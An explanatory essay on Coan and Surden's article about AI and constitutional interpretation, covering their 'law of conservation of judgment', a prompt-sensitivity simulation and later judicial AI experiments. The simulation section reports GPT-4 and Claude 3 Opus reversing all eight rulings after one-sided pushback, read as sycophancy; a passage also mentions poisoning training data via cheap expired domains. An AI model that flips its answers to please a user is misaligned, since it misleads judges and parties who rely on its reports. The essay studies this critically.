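In *The Variable Determinacy Thesis* (2011), Surden argued that many legal questions have no determinate answer, but that others are comparatively clear and better suited to computers. He thought scholars had largely overlooked the clear ones. His article with Coan gives statutory deadlines and some age-based laws as examples. Courts may still make exceptions to such rules, but the rules leave them much less discretion than a phrase like "equal protection" does.

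Language models made the question more pressing because they can respond to almost any legal question a user types. Surden discussed them in a 2024 *Fordham Law Review* article, *ChatGPT, AI Large Language Models, and Law*. He and Coan took from it their working definition of AI as the use of computers for tasks that typically require intelligence when people do them. They also cite it on practical uses such as summarizing documents and criticizing drafts. The organizers of an event called *The Future of Legal Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* invited Surden to discuss how AI may affect hiring and the training of junior lawyers.

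The two men's interests complemented each other, since Coan had mostly written about cases in which the law does not determine the answer and Surden had drawn attention to those in which it does. Both have ties to Stanford, but nothing in their article indicates that they were there at the same time or how they met.

### From the symposium to the article

The public record of Coan and Surden's collaboration begins with a conference on AI and the Constitution at the University of Colorado on April 19, 2024. The conference merged two annual events, one on artificial intelligence and one on constitutional law (Colorado Law, 2024). Silicon Flatirons, the university's technology law center, ran it with the Byron R. White Center, which studies constitutional law.

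The program, Silicon Flatirons' *2024 Rothgerber Conference*, shows that Surden gave the keynote and moderated a panel on using AI to interpret the Constitution and other legal documents. Coan was one of the panel's four speakers. His speaker page, Silicon Flatirons' *Andrew Coan*, listed his interests as the Supreme Court, federalism, executive power and constitutional interpretation, and did not mention AI. Yonathan Arbel, another speaker, had written with David Hoffman about using language models to interpret contracts. Coan and Surden later thanked Arbel for comments and cited that work often.

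The panel's description already contained much of the article's thesis. It mentioned critics who thought that objective interpretation by AI might be an illusion, because nobody can eliminate the value judgments behind legal interpretation. It added that earlier debates about originalism and other methods had covered many of the same questions. The program does not identify the description's writer or the critics, so it is unclear from the program whether the idea came from Coan or Surden. But Coan's CV lists his talk that day as "Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation", the title he and Surden then used for their article.

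Surden's keynote supplied another part of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Surden, 2025) gives an overview of recent changes in the technology. In her *Foreword* to the symposium issue, Natalie Tiggleman, an editor of the *University of Colorado Law Review*, writes that Surden explained in the keynote that AI can draft any conceivable argument, including hundreds that contradict one another, and that he and Coan applied this conclusion to constitutional interpretation.

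Coan and Surden wrote the article in mid-2024. They had also been trying out AI in their own work, on grant applications, fundraising appeals and letters of recommendation. In one experiment, they gave Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, an outline and an introduction written by a person. In about six hours they had a 10,000-word draft of a law review essay, which they thought would otherwise have taken them two solid weeks. They did not submit the draft to any journal because academic norms about writing with AI were still unsettled. They state that people wrote all of the text in their joint article. The footnote on the experiment is dated March 9, 2024, so they may have started before the symposium.

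Coan and Surden (2024) posted a draft online dated November 12, 2024. Coan announced it two days later in a Balkinization post with the same title. On December 16 Lawfare published a shorter version, "AI and Constitutional Interpretation: The Law of Conservation of Judgment". The full article appeared in the law review's symposium issue in 2025.

The article does not state who contributed what. It aims to start a conversation between experts in constitutional interpretation and experts in AI, which suggests that Coan and Surden divided the work by expertise. A few footnotes offer firmer clues. According to one, a passage on constitutional amendments adapts an article Coan wrote with Anuj Desai in 2015, though this does not show who drafted the rest.

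AI has not become a regular subject for Coan. His July 2026 CV lists the article, the Lawfare version and the symposium talk, but no later work on it.

### Links to Coan's earlier work

Coan's article with Surden draws on his constitutional theory. They cite his *Dobbs* article repeatedly, along with both papers he wrote with Schwartz. They also take a point from his 2015 article with Desai, that the choice of interpretive method matters more when a constitution is hard to amend, because people who could change the text without effort could reverse any ruling they disliked. The clearest evidence of the connection is the last sentence of their article, which says that "there is no escaping the burdens of judgment", the same words Coan had used in his 2023 post.

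The link to *Rationing the Constitution* is much less certain. Coan and Surden do not cite the book, even where they discuss courts with too many cases. There they rely on other scholars, including Bruhl and David Marcus, who both commented on the book in 2019. They do cite Coan's *Eight Futures of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, which he first presented at the *Wisconsin Law Review*'s symposium on the book, but only as background on where conservative justices might go next.

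Coan's earlier interest in judicial capacity may still have influenced the article. He and Surden repeatedly ask how much time a judge has for each case, and they expect AI to appeal most to busy lower courts. This is an inference, since many scholars who haven't read Coan also worry about crowded courts. The article also describes the justices' caseload as "undemanding". That is compatible with Coan's book on the Supreme Court's limited capacity, which was mainly about the cases the Court would face if it adopted different legal tests. But he and Surden do not explore whether AI could help the Court decide more of those cases.

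## What did Coan and Surden conclude about AI and the Constitution?

Coan and Surden conclude that language models can help judges with much of their work, but that hard constitutional cases will still depend on someone's moral or political judgment. A judge who hands a case to a model has to choose the model, word the question and decide whether to accept the answer, and the company that built the model has made choices too. Coan and Surden leave open whether people or models interpret the Constitution better, and expect the answer to vary from task to task.

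### Why AI looks like a neutral judge

Since at least Jeremy Bentham's time, some formalists have hoped for laws so clear that a machine could apply them without bias. The American realists of the 1920s and after thought this was impossible, and also undesirable because somebody has to settle conflicts between people with different values. The hope persisted, and some originalists have recently turned to corpus linguistics, which uses computers to study how people used a word in large collections of old texts. Coan and Surden find this interesting but limited, since a judge still has to choose the texts and decide what the statistics mean.

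A language model seems to go much further, because a judge can ask it whether a law is constitutional and get a fluent, reasoned opinion almost instantly. The model has no party or career, and its answers sound confident even where reasonable lawyers would disagree. Earlier legal software failed in obvious ways, so its users knew to be careful. Coan and Surden have met several judges who came close to treating language models as objective oracles.

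They argue against this view with an example from the Third Amendment, which forbids quartering soldiers in a private house in peacetime without the owner's consent. They asked two models whether it barred the governor of Colorado from moving into someone's house without permission. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered no, because a governor is not a soldier. Claude 3 Opus answered yes, reasoning that the amendment covers any agent of the government. GPT-4o's answer took "soldier" literally, while Claude's followed the amendment's purpose. Judges usually choose between those readings themselves, but a judge who consulted only one model might not have noticed the choice.

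Coan and Surden consider neither answer wrong in any straightforward sense. This is a little generous to Claude, whose answer included the claim that the amendment "has been interpreted to apply to any agent of the government". That claim about past decisions could be false, and Coan and Surden do not check it. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so one answer from each model is weak evidence of a lasting difference between them.

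### The law of conservation of judgment

Coan and Surden call their main claim the law of conservation of judgment. They argue that value judgment removed from one stage of a constitutional decision reappears at another, much as matter and energy change form without disappearing.

Some of the judgment moves to the model's developers. They choose the texts it learns from, provide sample answers that teach it what a good response looks like, and add hidden instructions to each conversation. Some models also store facts about their users, so a judge who often asks for originalist analysis might start to receive it without asking. Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) reproduces a reply from Claude about the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote for it. Claude points out that Anthropic can revise this document without any democratic process.

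Outsiders may also have some influence. According to a panelist quoted in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?*, research at Google found that a person could plant a false fact in a model's training data by buying expired web domains for as little as $60.

How a judge words the question also matters. Coan and Surden imagine a justice who must decide whether Congress had the power to pass the Clean Air Act. The justice might ask a model whether the original Constitution gave Congress a general power to address national problems or strictly limited it to the powers listed. This may be a false choice, because the founding public could have understood the listed powers broadly. Any answer also depends on how clear the historical evidence must be and which side loses if the evidence falls short. A judge could leave these matters to the model, but would need a reason for doing so.

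The paper argues convincingly that nobody can eliminate judgment from hard cases. Its comparison with physics is weaker. Coan and Surden call the comparison rough and acknowledge that nobody can readily measure how much judgment different people exercise, but without a measure we can't tell whether the total stays the same. Their account suggests that it varies, since they think a statutory deadline leaves a judge far less discretion than a dispute about abortion does. A clear rule, or a machine that applied one, might therefore reduce judgment even if some always remained.

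### From research help to deciding cases

Coan and Surden have few worries about modest uses of AI, such as explaining an unfamiliar area of law, summarizing dozens of briefs or criticizing a draft opinion. They would even let a model write the draft if the judge gives detailed instructions and reviews the result independently. Judges already sign opinions that their law clerks wrote, often from vaguer instructions than a responsible judge would give a model.

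The difficult theoretical questions begin when a judge relies on a model's reading of the Constitution. The judge might ask the model about only one step, such as the original meaning of a clause, or ask it to decide the whole case. Coan and Surden thought the models of 2024 were poor at limiting their answers to a particular time, such as 1789, which is a serious problem for an originalist.

A justice could also tell the model to apply a specific method, but would have to decide how fully to describe it, perhaps by uploading a book by Justice Antonin Scalia. Justices would probably delegate more if they liked the results, so their own views could determine the outcomes they had supposedly handed over, which Coan and Surden call "a kind of human tail wagging the AI dog".

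Coan and Surden see more promise for AI in busy lower courts than in the Supreme Court. Lower-court judges have more cases and less help, and Supreme Court precedent already answers most of the constitutional questions they face. Where nearly all judges would reach the same result, a model probably will too. Mistakes also do less damage there, since a district court's decision sets no precedent. The justices mostly decide cases with plausible arguments on both sides, and they value that power. Coan and Surden expect that some lower courts will be unable to resist letting models decide routine matters, at first behind a "fig leaf" of human judgment.

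But somebody has to decide which cases are routine. Coan and Surden suggest in the article that models might help with the sorting. In *AI and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024), their shorter version for Lawfare, they ask for careful oversight and a robust way to identify routine cases. A person whose unusual case is wrongly classed as routine might never get a judge's full attention.

Judges have started using AI, though the reported uses are mostly modest. Althouse (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that over 60 percent of judges in one survey had used it, and asks how the researchers worded the question. In the same report, Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, calls an AI tool an extra set of eyes and says it instantly produces a chronology that could take his clerks an hour. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, thinks overburdened courts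 will probably be unable to resist having AI draft their rulings.

Coan and Surden advise judges to use the most capable models, supply the relevant legal texts and check the output. They also recommend asking the same question in several ways, requesting competing views and having the model list its assumptions. When they asked for various perspectives on the Third Amendment question, both models gave several instead of one confident answer. The advice is sensible, but following it takes time, which is scarcest for the judges who could gain most from AI.

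### The 2024 simulation

Coan and Surden gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus the questions from two Supreme Court cases to show how much a prompt (the instruction a user gives a model) can affect a constitutional decision. The question from *Dobbs* was whether all bans on elective abortion before viability, the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb, are unconstitutional. The question from *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) was whether to overrule *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), which had allowed universities to consider race in admissions.

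Coan and Surden told each model to write as a Supreme Court justice and apply the law as of June 1, 2022, a few weeks before *Dobbs*. They asked each question with four different instructions. One named no method of interpretation, and another asked for the liberal living constitutionalism of Justices William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall. A short originalist prompt only named the method. A long one added that original meaning is often unclear and that it counts as settled only if at least 75 percent of the public at the time would have recognized it. When the meaning wasn't settled, the model could consider precedent, moral reasoning and other factors.

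| Instruction | Are all bans before viability unconstitutional? | Should the Court overrule *Grutter*? |
|---|---|---|
| No method named | Yes | No |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | No |
| Originalism, short prompt | No | Yes |
| Originalism, long prompt | Yes | Yes in the article's table, no in its text |

The two models agreed on all eight answers. Both followed the precedents of the time when the prompt named no method, and overruled them when given the short originalist prompt.

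The article contradicts itself about the long originalist prompt. In its table, both models overrule *Grutter*, but according to the text, they found the original meaning unclear on both abortion and affirmative action and followed precedent. The shorter accounts in Lawfare and on Balkinization don't report this prompt's results separately, so they don't resolve the conflict. If the table is right, the longer description changed the abortion answer but not the affirmative action answer. That would weaken the article's claim that changing the prompt reliably changed the outcome.

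When given the short originalist prompt, both models rejected affirmative action, although most scholars who have studied the question think the Fourteenth Amendment's original meaning allows it. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had learned to associate originalism with political conservatism. The models may also have learned how the Supreme Court decided the two cases, since both decisions were public by 2024.

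When Coan and Surden then presented standard counterarguments, both models reversed all eight answers. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, a language model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. They ask which answer a judge should accept if a model always agrees with the last person who spoke to it.

The test can't distinguish sycophancy from persuasion. The counterarguments printed in the article are all on one side, including a flat statement that abortion is not a right deeply rooted in American history. They end with the words "rewrite your decision", which a model could reasonably treat as an instruction to change the result, although the prompt required only a clear yes or no. Even a conscientious judge might change position after hearing new arguments from only one side.

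One detail does favor sycophancy. The printed counterarguments were directed at an opinion that the model had written in the style of Brennan and Marshall, who would be unlikely to give up abortion rights because nineteenth-century states banned abortion. The model dropped the method it had been told to use, which looks more like compliance than persuasion. In a better test, researchers would tell the model that it may keep its answer, then compare the effects of strong arguments, weak arguments and a simple request to reconsider. If weak arguments changed as many answers as strong ones, sycophancy would be the more likely explanation.

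Coan and Surden call the simulation illustrative and warn against generalizing from it. They say a more robust version would have included both parties' briefs and run hundreds or thousands of queries.

### The case for using AI anyway

Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer and former Supreme Court clerk, thinks AI can already decide cases. Marginal Revolution's *Claude 3 for SCOTUS?* (2024) quotes his account of giving Claude 3 Opus the briefs in the 37 cases the Supreme Court had decided so far that term. Claude reached the Court's result in 27 of them, and Unikowsky often found its analysis of the other ten more persuasive than the Court's. This test was closer to real judging than Coan and Surden's simulation, because Claude had arguments from both sides. But the Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews, so someone who guessed "reverse" every time would also match its results fairly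 often.

Coan and Surden write that Unikowsky understands these models far better than most lawyers and judges do, but they find him too enthusiastic. They argue that many constitutional cases have no objectively correct answer for a model to find. When a model matches the Court in such a case, that shows only that it made similar choices. Unikowsky could reply that a model that makes value judgments is still worth using if it reasons as well as the justices and works much faster. The article has no real answer to this, because Coan and Surden accept that choosing between people and models always means comparing them.

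The justices have noticed Unikowsky's experiments. Above the Law quotes Justice Kagan's remark that Claude "did an exceptional job" with a problem that had divided the Court twice, about the Confrontation Clause right of defendants to face prosecution witnesses. In March 2026, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, Justice Samuel Alito asked Unikowsky during an oral argument whether the Court should have Claude decide the case. In 2025 Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the justices' questions from a case he had argued. Ho and Martin (2026) found many of its answers plausible in *An AI Playground for the Courts*, though it sometimes missed the point of a question.

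Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal court of appeals, has made a much more limited proposal, that models might help judges find the ordinary meaning of words, as one tool among several. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), he asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer did not determine the outcome.

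Miller (2025), in *Extraordinary Meaning*, describes how Newsom developed the idea in a second opinion. A model's answers vary when someone repeats a question, but Newsom suggested that what the answers have in common might be evidence of a word's ordinary meaning. Miller extends this suggestion, proposing that judges collect many answers and sort them to find patterns, though he thinks practical problems make widespread use undesirable for now.

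Coan and Surden mostly agree with Newsom. Like him, they think models can help with ordinary meaning if judges vary their prompts and treat the answers as information. But a word in a modern insurance policy is much easier for a model to interpret than a constitutional phrase from 1789, and someone must still decide that ordinary meaning should control the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a more basic objection, that a legitimate legal interpretation requires more than putting words on a page. Coan and Surden set aside the related question of whether human judges are morally special.

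Originalists could reasonably reply that most of them want to limit judges' discretion and never expected perfect neutrality. A court could publish one originalist prompt in advance and use it in every case, so that no judge could adjust the method to suit the parties.

Kieffaber (2025), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, takes a similar idea to its extreme. He imagines a new country whose only judge is a language model that tells citizens in advance exactly how it would rule on anything they plan to do. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law, would have to call this a utopia because they value predictability above all. But he assumes the machine works and largely leaves originalism out of his argument.

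Coan and Surden would point out that somebody must write the published prompt. In their simulation, a short and a long description of originalism produced opposite answers on abortion, so the wording could decide a case before anyone filed it. They would add that choosing originalism needs a moral justification. An originalist can accept both points and still prefer making one choice openly, before anyone knows which parties it will help, to making hidden choices in every case. The law of conservation of judgment doesn't show that this preference is mistaken.

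### Experiments since the article

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had considered in an earlier experiment. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, but GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done. Prompts designed to make it act more like a human judge failed.

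This may be compatible with Coan and Surden's finding that prompts changed the results, since a model could rigidly apply whichever rules its user chooses. Coan and Surden changed the legal method, whereas Posner and Saran tried to make the model consider something other than law.

In an April 2026 lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner reported that AI models made no mistakes in deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong. He still doubts that AI will replace judges. He argues that models learn from the reasons judges give publicly, which may differ from their real ones. A *Washington Post* column excerpted in University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* said the war-crimes result shows either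 that human judges are fallible or that they are wiser than AI. Choosing between these interpretations requires a view about what judges are for, as Coan and Surden would expect.

Contract law provides the best evidence that the choice of model matters. In Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked several models whether someone should break a contract to make more money elsewhere if the other side could be fully compensated. They found that GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent of the time. Telling the models to act as attorneys moved some toward breach and others away from it. The differences between models were much larger than those Coan and Surden found, though the models were giving business advice instead of deciding constitutional cases.

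Coan and Surden's central argument also applies to models better than those of 2024, because someone must still choose a model and tell it what to do. Sensitivity to wording will probably also last in some form, since language models respond to the words in a prompt. The eight reversals are a much less reliable guide to current models. They came from a small test of two systems that newer ones have long since replaced, and neither Posner and Saran's experiment nor the contract study tested whether a model abandons a constitutional ruling when a user argues against it.
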